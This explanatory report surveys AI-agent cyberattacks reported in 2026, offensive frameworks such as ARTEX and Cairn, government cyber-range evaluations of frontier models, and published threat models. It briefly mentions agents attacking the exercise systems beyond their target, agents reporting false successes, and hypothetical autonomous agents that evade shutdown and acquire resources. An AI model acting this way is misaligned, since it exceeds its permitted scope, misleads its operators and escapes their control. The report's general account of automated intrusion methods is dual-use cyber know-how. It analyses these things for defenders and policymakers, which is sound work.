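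Acronis says in its summary that the operator presumably wanted to make money and that any affiliation is unclear, but in its introduction it refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". The mix of targets fits a financial motive better, because a spy would have little use for gambling sites and e-commerce platforms. But the targets also include military systems and emergency services, and an operator who collects access to all of these could later sell some of it to a government. The operator worked from Taiwan, but that does not establish the motive or whether the operator had a sponsor.

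### exploit_agent and the claim of a first

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a system it named exploit_agent, which researchers had found on an exposed server. Otto reports that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement.

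exploit_agent exploits the delay between the release of a security update and the moment when everyone has installed it. The update itself gives clues to the flaw that it fixes. The system linked several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models on the operator's own hardware. They watched widely used software for updates, inferred what each one had repaired, wrote code to exploit the flaw and launched it automatically against systems whose owners hadn't yet updated.

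The server also held scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give a hacker continuing control of a website. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers. Stolen data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

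The public evidence doesn't establish that exploit_agent carried out the thefts unattended. The code shows that it could run that way, and the stolen data shows that somebody broke into French websites, but an outsider would need logs linking those break-ins to the agent running on its own. Google may well have such logs, since it examined the attacker's own server, but the news accounts don't describe any.

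Other attackers' experience also suggests a working pipeline may still fail often. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year. We can infer little about exploit_agent from that increase, because exploit_agent relied on flaws that developers had already fixed.

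The attribution is weak because it rests on Russian-language comments in the code, including an instruction in a settings file to enter API keys (the credentials for an AI service) there and not in a chat. Google named no group or state. The comments suggest that whoever wrote the code, or asked a model to write it, was comfortable in Russian, but that person may have passed the system on to someone else. Matthews calls the users of such systems criminals, but the identity and motive of the users in this case are unclear.

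Ten weeks earlier, Google had said that it had seen nothing like this. Journalists reported that statement in two versions, which imply different amounts of change between September and November. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026), Google had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild. SiliconANGLE's wording is similar. CyberInsider reported a narrower claim, that Google had not seen anyone run an autonomous system that both discovers zero-days and exploits them against real targets.

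If the broader version is right, exploit_agent is the kind of attack that Google had not yet seen in September, but under the narrower one Google could repeat its September statement today, because exploit_agent started from published fixes and didn't need zero-days. Both versions cover only what Google had observed. The September report covered the second quarter, and exploit_agent could have been running for some time before anyone found the server.

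The word "first" is also doubtful because there are earlier candidates. Gambit's retail attacker had been running harnesses almost unattended since July. In October, a month before Google's announcement, Fagerland described his findings as evidence that agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. An even earlier claim concerned a July attack on Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes that attack to suspected Chinese hackers, though many of the professionals in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* stopped short of calling it fully autonomous.

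These claims are partly about different things. The Chinese-speaking hacker sent agents against a chosen set of shops and then apparently let them work alone. Each break-in was close to the highest degree of automation, but a person had still decided what kind of business to attack. exploit_agent automated an earlier step, because each new software update gave it a new way in without anyone having to ask. A person still had to set it up and supply the keys, and its concentration on French websites suggests that someone may have steered it towards them. Google's announcement is good evidence that attackers have combined finding a flaw and exploiting it in one automatic process, but weaker evidence that nobody had done so before.

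### What the known cases leave out

The table sets the six main cases side by side.

| Case | Agents | Result | Human role | Operator | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | A coding agent | Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations in about a month | Directed the work | One person | Anthropic's monitoring of its service |
| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Several | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Built the framework | Suspected criminal | Mandiant's investigation |
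| Retail attacks, from July 2026 | Agents in three harnesses | 27 or more companies in six days; 600,000 card records | Very little after launch | Financially motivated | The operator's staging server |
| Cairn spree, from September 2026 | Teams of agents that Cairn coordinates | More than 100 companies in about three weeks; data theft uncertain | Short instructions and a choice of targets | Chinese speaker | Exposed control panel |
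| BOSSAI, reported November 2026 | 12 | Hundreds of targets in 11 countries; breaches at universities and emergency services | Built the system, then told agents not to interrupt | One person in Taiwan | The operator's exposed infrastructure |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Several | Data from French websites; number of breaches undisclosed | None during the intrusion, according to Google | Russian-language code comments | Exposed server |

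The table contains only operations that someone caught and chose to publish. In four of the six cases, as the last column shows, researchers learned what they know from the operator's own servers or control panels. Hackers who lock their control panels are much less likely to appear on such a list, so the known cases may make criminals who use agents look more careless than they usually are. The table may also overrepresent noisy tools. Otto reports that the tools in Google's November report gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, and a quieter system would be harder to find.

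On the other hand, the published cases probably overstate how often such attacks succeed, because a security company has little reason to write about an operator whose agents achieved nothing. Only the two retail campaigns have a published count of attempts. The Chinese-speaking hacker's agents got into roughly one target in twelve. The operator in Gambit's case did better, compromising 27 companies in 105 attack projects, but Gambit counted compromises "to varying degrees", so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Nearly all the publishers also sell security products or AI models, which gives them a reason to prefer striking cases.

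The dates also can't show how fast the practice is spreading. Five of the six cases come from 2026. Criminals very likely used more agents that year, but researchers also learned where to look. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious Cairn panels within weeks of starting his search. Nobody knows how many he would have found if he had started in the spring, or how many users of other tools he would have missed.

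## How did ready-made attack frameworks spread?

Cairn is what security agencies call an agentic offensive framework, a ready-made package that connects models to hacking tools so that agents can carry out much of an intrusion. The user supplies a model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides the work among agents and runs the actions they choose. GTG-1002's hackers had to build their own framework in 2025, but by 2026 anyone could download one for free.

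### Tools for legal break-ins

Developers wrote these frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The UK government's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* describes an industry of testing companies, developers who make tools for them, and groups that carry out offensive operations for clients. Much of the testing is repetitive. A large company may have thousands of systems connected to the internet. Human testers on a limited budget will concentrate on the most important ones, but agents can test the rest cheaply.

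A developer can tell users to get the system owner's permission but can't enforce this once the code is public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the result as software "originally designed for red teaming" (simulating an attack) "being applied beyond its defensive purpose" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The frameworks also supply the ability to orchestrate agents, which had recently set the most dangerous hackers apart. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that this ability had replaced technical skill as the difference between high-risk and low-risk users. That difference may have shrunk since, because a free package now has the orchestration built in.

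### The rise and withdrawal of ARTEX

ARTEX became the best-known framework within a few months. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it as open-source code on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer.

Hackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, lists targets in ten industries, including finance, government, defence and healthcare. In one of the two campaigns it highlights, hackers seeking money attacked South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

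The other was a supply chain attack, in which hackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. The supplier was ConnectWise, which sells software for managing computer systems. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Microsoft blames a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese government. The group had also tried to break into hundreds of other organisations.

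Two versions of the FBI's alert differ on the damage from the ConnectWise attack. One says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts, while the text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to them. The second version fits better with Microsoft's finding that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, although the group did gain lasting, privileged access to cloud systems at many organisations.

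On 8 October the developer withdrew ARTEX from public view, denied any connection with the attacks, and said that ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing. The developer also said that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates. YAC News points out that this is ambiguous, because "closed source" suggests that the developer may keep the code privately, while "no longer updated" suggests that development has ended.

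The withdrawal came too late to have much effect, because people who had already downloaded ARTEX still had it. Five weeks later, the FBI reported that attackers could still get copies, modified versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) recounts speaking to several people who were passing the code on.

Nobody knows how many hackers use ARTEX. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the total number of installations is much higher. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the 1,000 servers held tools like ARTEX. But one person can run several servers, and some ARTEX panels may belong to legitimate testers, as some of the Cairn panels Fagerland found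 seemed to.

Because ARTEX is notorious, people also readily suspect it when systems fail. The FBI published its alert during a series of outages at Microsoft 365, the US aviation authority and several banks. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX, and technical faults explained several of them.

### The campaigns against Japan

ARTEX was only one of the tools hackers used against Japan. In October, TrendAI described three other operations, which it had reconstructed from servers the attackers left exposed. AI did much more of the work in some than in others, according to The Hacker News.

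The most automated operation used the 44 agents of CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing framework. The agents covered every stage from reconnaissance to data theft and also wrote reports. In a short period in October, they checked for weaknesses at at least 19 identifiable organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format, which TrendAI took as a sign that the platform had produced them in a structured process. The organisations were targeted but not necessarily breached.

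In the second operation, a person led the attack and used a model to speed up planning and tool-making. Over 24 days in August and September, the attacker stole land and business records, logins and emails from a mapping server. The attacker also targeted AI services, apparently to get large amounts of computing capacity cheaply. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found a related scheme, in which ARTEX users with links to China used stolen AI credentials to pay for agents that hunted for more.

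The third operation relied least on AI, which an experienced hacker used only to develop tools and scripts. That hacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October, so a skilled person can still do a lot without a swarm.

TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator, and The Hacker News names no culprit for any of them. TrendAI had the attackers' tools, target lists and command histories, which is more than most victims see, but this evidence still showed the hackers' methods much more clearly than their identities.

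### Do the frameworks change more than speed and scale?

In an assessment published on 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

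CISA mainly argues that the frameworks let hackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, without changing the hackers' techniques or the weaknesses they attack. The NCSC had similarly reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses were new, and Microsoft had found that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques.

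There is fairly good evidence that these attacks move quickly. Microsoft and Canadian officials both describe cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's study of a hacker who used CyberStrikeAI to attack an internet provider. Within seven minutes of the first recovered command, the operation was searching subscriber records. By the thirteenth minute, it had spread to three more servers and was running several lines of work at once.

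These times come from successful attacks, and the seven minutes exclude any earlier preparation. The attacks were fast, but none of the assessments compares them with a matched set of human break-ins, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the framework.

The frameworks' effect on the scale of attacks is harder to measure. Greig reports that companies that help victims recover from attacks told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The frameworks probably account for some of that increase, but the figures cover breaches of every kind.

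The known cases support the claim about techniques. TrendAI concluded that, despite the extra labour AI provides, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". GTG-1002's agents also relied on familiar techniques.

CISA's claim about weaknesses is less certain. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several Asian universities and had allegedly discovered a zero-day in the process. If so, at least one framework has done more than speed up attacks on known flaws. Agents outside these packages have also widened the range of flaws hackers can use, since GTG-10007 confirmed new ones in a security product and exploit_agent worked from recent software updates. CISA's statement describes most attacks so far, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the frameworks can do.

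Old weaknesses can become more dangerous when agents look for them. The FBI says that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old applications. A human intruder might never have checked these, so their owners were relying partly on attackers' lack of time. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, similarly warned that hackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

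The FBI and the NCSC disagree somewhat about how much the frameworks help unskilled hackers. The FBI says that people with minimal expertise can now run complex operations against many targets. The NCSC says that the tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, yet it also calls them "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the frameworks give people existing techniques that they hadn't used before. There is still little evidence about complete beginners, because several of the best-documented users, including Storm-0940, were established hacking groups before ARTEX existed.

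### What the assessments imply for defenders

If the techniques and most of the weaknesses are familiar, familiar defences should still work. CISA recommends taking unnecessary systems off the internet, installing updates promptly, using logins that resist phishing, and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. The NCSC thinks such good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

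Responding to an attack in time is harder than detecting it. The FBI says ARTEX's noisy traffic may set off alarms, but an alarm is of little use if nobody acts on it for three hours. CISA therefore advises organisations to decide beforehand who may carry out emergency measures and to test those measures.

This is a lot to ask of small organisations. In Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives the example of a worker at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. Thomas wants the government to pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring for such utilities. Unlike more written guidance, that would address the delay directly.

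Defenders may not always have the advantage of noisy attackers. The NCSC warns that future frameworks might emphasise stealth more, and says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation.

### When spies and thieves use the same tool

Investigators used to learn a good deal from an attacker's tools. If only one group had ever used a certain piece of malware, finding it on a network pointed strongly to that group. But if a spy service and a lone thief are equally likely to use ARTEX, finding it doesn't change the odds between them.

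Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. Two are Chinese state groups, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Two others, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, carry Microsoft's label for North Korea. The last two are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358, and Microsoft uses "Storm" for groups it is still working to identify. Criminals who attack banks also use ARTEX. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, adds that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of it, so the number of users could grow.

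The framework also makes its users' behaviour look more alike. Microsoft says that the most reliable sign of ARTEX is a burst of varied requests at machine speed. Defenders can use that sign to recognise the tool and help stop the attack, but every user's agents may produce it. Chinese text in the code is as poor a guide to an attacker's origin as exploit_agent's Russian comments. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX systems, partly because they are capable and cheap, which appeals to hackers anywhere.

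Other evidence can still identify who used a shared tool. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, which it says has been active since 2021, even though many others had the same tool. CrowdStrike, another security company, described the hacker behind attacks on South Korea's financial sector as an "unknown threat actor". Both attackers used ARTEX, so Microsoft must have had other evidence that CrowdStrike lacked, such as information about the attacker's infrastructure or earlier attacks.

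Variants of the tool may help a little with attribution. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of ARTEX into 11 families of modified copies, according to YAC News. A rare variant narrows the list of suspects more than a common one, until someone copies it. The seller of ARTEX PRO may also have customer records, but investigators would need the seller's cooperation or a way to compel it.

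One altered copy of ARTEX contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People downloaded it about 9,000 times, and researchers found 62 internet-facing installations in early November. There is no public report that anyone used the backdoor. But if someone did, investigators could trace an attack to a hacker's ARTEX server and blame that hacker for an attack that someone else launched through the backdoor.

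Analysts have been able to attribute attacks made with a shared tool before. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for penetration testers, went on sale in 2012, and pirated copies spread to both ransomware gangs and state hackers. The Russian intelligence hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020 also used it. Analysts learned to give less weight to the program and more to how each group set it up and used it. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, won a US court order that helped them disrupt servers running pirated copies.

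ARTEX is harder to control than Cobalt Strike because its developer gave the code away, so there was never a list of approved customers to check its users against. It also does more of the hacker's work. People mainly use Cobalt Strike to control computers they have already broken into, and they usually decide what to do next, so analysts could study those decisions for signs of a particular group. ARTEX's agents make many of the decisions, so two unrelated hackers who use it may behave in much the same way. A government could hide among criminals by using the same popular package, which is easier than imitating a named group.

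## What do large numbers of agents change for an attacker?

Breaking into a network can take hours or days of skilled work. Criminal gangs and intelligence services therefore had to choose among targets, because their skilled members had time to attack only so many networks at once. Agents loosen that limit, because an operator can add more of them within minutes and stop paying for them when the job is over.

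### Labour and cost

Human review can still limit the pace of an attack, as when GTG-1002's operators reviewed the agents' findings before approving a break-in. Even if every hour of agent work needed a ten-minute review, one reviewer could keep about six jobs going, which isn't far from the tenfold gain Anthropic estimated. BOSSAI's operator removed this limit by telling the agents not to interrupt.

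*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that states with little hacking talent may be able to run sophisticated intrusions by combining a few operators with powerful agents. It doesn't claim that anyone can now do this, since GTG-1002 was already a highly capable group. Britain's NCSC expects the goals of hostile groups to stay much the same, but its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the groups' speed, scale and efficiency.

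An attack makes financial sense for a criminal when the likely takings, multiplied by the chance of success, exceed the cost. Fagerland's estimate of $5,000 for the Cairn spree is about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites the agents tried. Few thieves would pay a skilled hacker for a day's work on a small shop that might yield $100, but a $4 attempt is a reasonable bet. Agents therefore make it worthwhile to attack victims who used to be too small to target. This assumes that a break-in yields something valuable, which is uncertain in the Cairn case.

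As labour becomes less of a constraint, the cost of running the models matters more. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike study of four attackers who used agents in 2026. Two had sophisticated harnesses, while the other two had simple ones and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to expanding such a campaign is the budget for tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge, rather than engineering. It warned that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next twelve months.

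Two successful attackers are weak evidence for that forecast, and someone who uses a simple harness may still be skilled. But the finding fits the Cairn spree, which needed only very short instructions. Attackers can also afford the tokens more easily than before. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes their lower costs largely to the free frameworks, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI services.

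### Many targets or one deep intrusion

An attacker gains more from extra agents when the work can be split up. Attacks on a thousand online shops are separate jobs, so the agents hardly need to communicate. In a deep intrusion into one ministry, most steps depend on the one before. For example, agents cannot search a database until they have found a way to reach it. Fetterman says a swarm's efficiency depends mainly on how far the task can run in parallel and whether the attacker will pay for the extra tokens.

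Fetterman illustrates the cost with an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Four agents solve a problem in half the time a single agent would need, but the answer costs twice as much because four agents each work half as long.

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent needs ten hours and $100 to break into a shop's website, and that four agents working together need five hours and $200. In ten hours, the four agents could break into two shops by working together or four by working separately, for $400 either way. A criminal with a long list of targets therefore wants many agents and very little teamwork. A spy has more reason to pay double for one target, since four agents working together might finish before a security team responds.

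Reliability matters more than speed in a long chain of steps. If an intrusion has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each works 95 per cent of the time, the whole intrusion succeeds about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the intrusion succeeds about 72 per cent of the time, nearly four times as often.

A success rate of 19 per cent would suit many criminals, because they don't much care which targets they get into and could expect to break into about nineteen out of a hundred similar ones. A spy who needs one particular ministry has only a 19 per cent chance of succeeding. More agents can't start step 20 before step 19 is done, but they can try several routes through the same step. If an agent got one fresh attempt at each failed step, reliability per step would rise from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the whole chain would succeed about 92 per cent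 of the time. But each failed attempt may also set off an alarm.

These figures assume that the steps are equally hard and that success at one doesn't affect the next. But in real intrusions, an agent that misunderstands the network may fail at several steps for the same reason, while one stolen administrator password can make the next ten steps easy. When successes and failures cluster like this, the full chain usually succeeds more than 19 per cent of the time for the same average reliability. Second attempts help less, though, because the agent is likely to repeat its mistake.

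### How well do agents handle long attacks?

The number 32 comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for exercises and tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built it, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its design. An agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. The task has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that measure the agent's progress. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

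In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, those success rates would correspond to about 96 and 98 per cent reliability per step. Ten attempts are too few for a precise figure, but the results are consistent with the idea that small gains in reliability per step greatly improve the chance of completing an attack with many steps.

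The tests also support CrowdStrike's point about budgets. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the model "struggled to penetrate a hardened, actively defended environment", which goes further than AISI's post. The post reports that the model failed on a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview later cleared both ranges.

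AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

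Twelve runs are still a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would succeed in all twelve about 7 per cent of the time. But if agents can finish deep intrusions this reliably, the distinction between criminals' and spies' needs matters less. An intelligence service could attack dozens of difficult targets at once, spend a few hundred dollars on model costs for each, and expect most of the attacks to work.

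Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains why real attacks could be harder. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if someone had already got them into the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, and nobody was watching for intruders. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more.

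Agents are less reliable at finding new flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security company Irregular's tests of the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

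### What happens when somebody defends the network?

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested attacking agents against AI defenders, whereas AISI's tests had no opponent. The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and entered two professional training networks, first unopposed and then against the defenders. One modelled a technology company, and the other was a military exercise with a hospital group and a government agency on separate systems.

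| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 as defender | alias2-mini, a smaller model, as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes | 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Hospital group and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | None | None |

With no defender, the same model took more than ten times as long on the second network. The agents had to break into two organisations separately, and they made little progress with some machines until they cracked an administrator password shared by six of them. On the company network, they could get everywhere with default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software flaws. The design and upkeep of a network can therefore slow agents down a great deal, even when no one is actively defending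 it.

On the military network, the Opus 4.6 defender shut the attacker out within 48 minutes. On the company network, it tripled the time the attack took but left default passwords on its own monitoring system, where the attacker found the new passwords the defender had just set. Both defenders also knew the whole network and started half an hour early, advantages that a real security team might lack.

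*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 20 contests, with attackers that imitated known state groups. The attackers got into the company network in all ten runs against it but never took over the military network. All these attackers used Opus 4.6, which was well behind Mythos Preview on AISI's test, so the results may understate what newer models can do. AISI has tested newer models, but without the live defenders used in these contests. Nobody has published the most important test, which would pit the newest models against a hardened network with live defenders.

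### Is a team better than one agent?

There is little direct evidence that several agents hack better than one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested both on a practice network of 15 machines with 27 "flags", pieces of data that an attacker collects to prove progress. In about eight hours, a single Opus 4.6 agent found 14 flags. A group of agents that worked in parallel without communicating also found 14. A team that could communicate reported 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

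Changing the model made more difference than changing the number of agents. Opus 4.5, the previous version, found eight flags with one agent and six with several. The test covered one practice network and had few usable runs, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for teams on larger networks. The researchers chose teams for their later experiments because teams seemed to perform better there, but those sessions weren't a controlled comparison. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines. That result shows that a team of agents can do well, but not that a single agent would have done worse.

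Tests of defending agents show more clearly that extra agents can be wasted. On a 30-machine network, the researchers compared 30 separate Opus 4.6 defenders, one per machine, with a single defender that controlled all of them. Both setups kept the attacker from capturing anything, but the 30 defenders cost $63 and the single one cost $1.31. In another experiment, the alias2-mini defender used 66 parallel agents on the company network. Most of their work was misdirected, and the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

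### Noise and false reports

Large numbers of agents also make many mistakes. In the military exercise, the attacker set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. A spy who wants to stay in one network for a year can't tolerate that many alerts, but a criminal targeting a thousand shops can, because one victim's alarm doesn't protect the others unless somebody shares the warning quickly.

Agents can also go beyond their target. When defenders blocked them in early experiments, some agents attacked the systems that ran the exercise, and the researchers had to give them explicit limits. In a secret operation, this could expose the whole effort.

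False reports of success become more of a problem as the number of attempts grows. Suppose, for illustration, that agents try 1,200 sites, get into 100 and wrongly report success at 5 per cent of the rest. Of the operator's 155 reports, 55 are false, and sorting through them takes a few days. If the targets are so difficult that only ten attempts succeed, the same error rate produces about 60 false reports, and most of the checking is wasted. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's findings by hand. Operators can reduce the problem by requiring evidence, as GTG-10007 did, although gathering it takes more tokens and may create more noise.

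### What defenders gain

Companies can also use agents to find the flaws in their own products that an attacker's agents could find. The NCSC's Richard Horne pointed out in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne credited AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. These fixes protect only the customers who install them, and exploit_agent used such updates to work out how to attack customers who hadn't.

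Defenders can also test their own networks cheaply, and they know things that an intruder has to discover. Default passwords and forgotten systems are easy to fix once somebody finds them. An organisation that had agents check for these every night would remove many of the openings that attackers' agents rely on.

Even so, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software makers were then already issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported its "marked rise" two months later.

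One reason for the imbalance is that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a shop's website, the attacker can move on to the next shop, but a hospital can't risk an agent accidentally disconnecting its patient records. The $1.31 defender kept the intruder out of all 30 machines by making every server unreachable, which would have kept out staff and customers as well.

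## Which threat models have been published, and where do they disagree?

Forecasts like Chismon's depend on assumptions about who will attack and what they will be able to do. A threat model is an explicit set of such assumptions, covering the actor, the actor's aim and capability, the target, and the harm that would follow. For example, a bank might plan for a criminal gang that can steal logins and would lock the payment system for ransom, costing the bank several million pounds. If the bank planned instead for a foreign spy service that wanted customers' records, it would worry less about backups and more about an intruder who reads files undetected for a year.

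Four published threat models deal with AI agents or automated hacking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes future agents that could run whole campaigns alone, and its researchers set out the main points in Just Security. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that such agents could cause a catastrophe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify the harm. The fourth is a May 2025 forecast by Britain's NCSC, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

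| Threat model | Actor | Aim | Capability | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | States first, criminals later, possibly the agents themselves | Espionage, sabotage, theft | Whole campaigns over weeks or months without people | Well-defended networks | More frequent and damaging attacks, with a small chance of catastrophe |
| Dubber and Lazar | States, then an agent that nobody controls | Coercion and deterrence | Whole attacks without people, and the ability to spread | Power, water and fuel | Catastrophe |
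| Murray and colleagues | Attackers of differing skill, in nine scenarios | Varies, including ransom and disruption | AI with given scores on hacking tests | Varies by scenario | Economic damage per year |
| NCSC | States and criminals of differing skill | Mostly the aims they have now | Skilled people helped by automation | Systems without the latest fixes, including infrastructure | More frequent and intense intrusions |

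### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

IAPS defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) as a system that could run an entire hacking campaign by itself, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. It has described the minimum level as what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million and, in Just Security, as what roughly tens of hackers could do with at least $1 million. Both are far beyond the Cairn spree, which cost about $5,000.

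Besides hacking, a HACCA would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and adapt to setbacks. A human operator could do some of this for it, but every contact with the agent would give investigators another way to find the operator. IAPS therefore thinks operators who fear identification have a reason to give their agents more autonomy.

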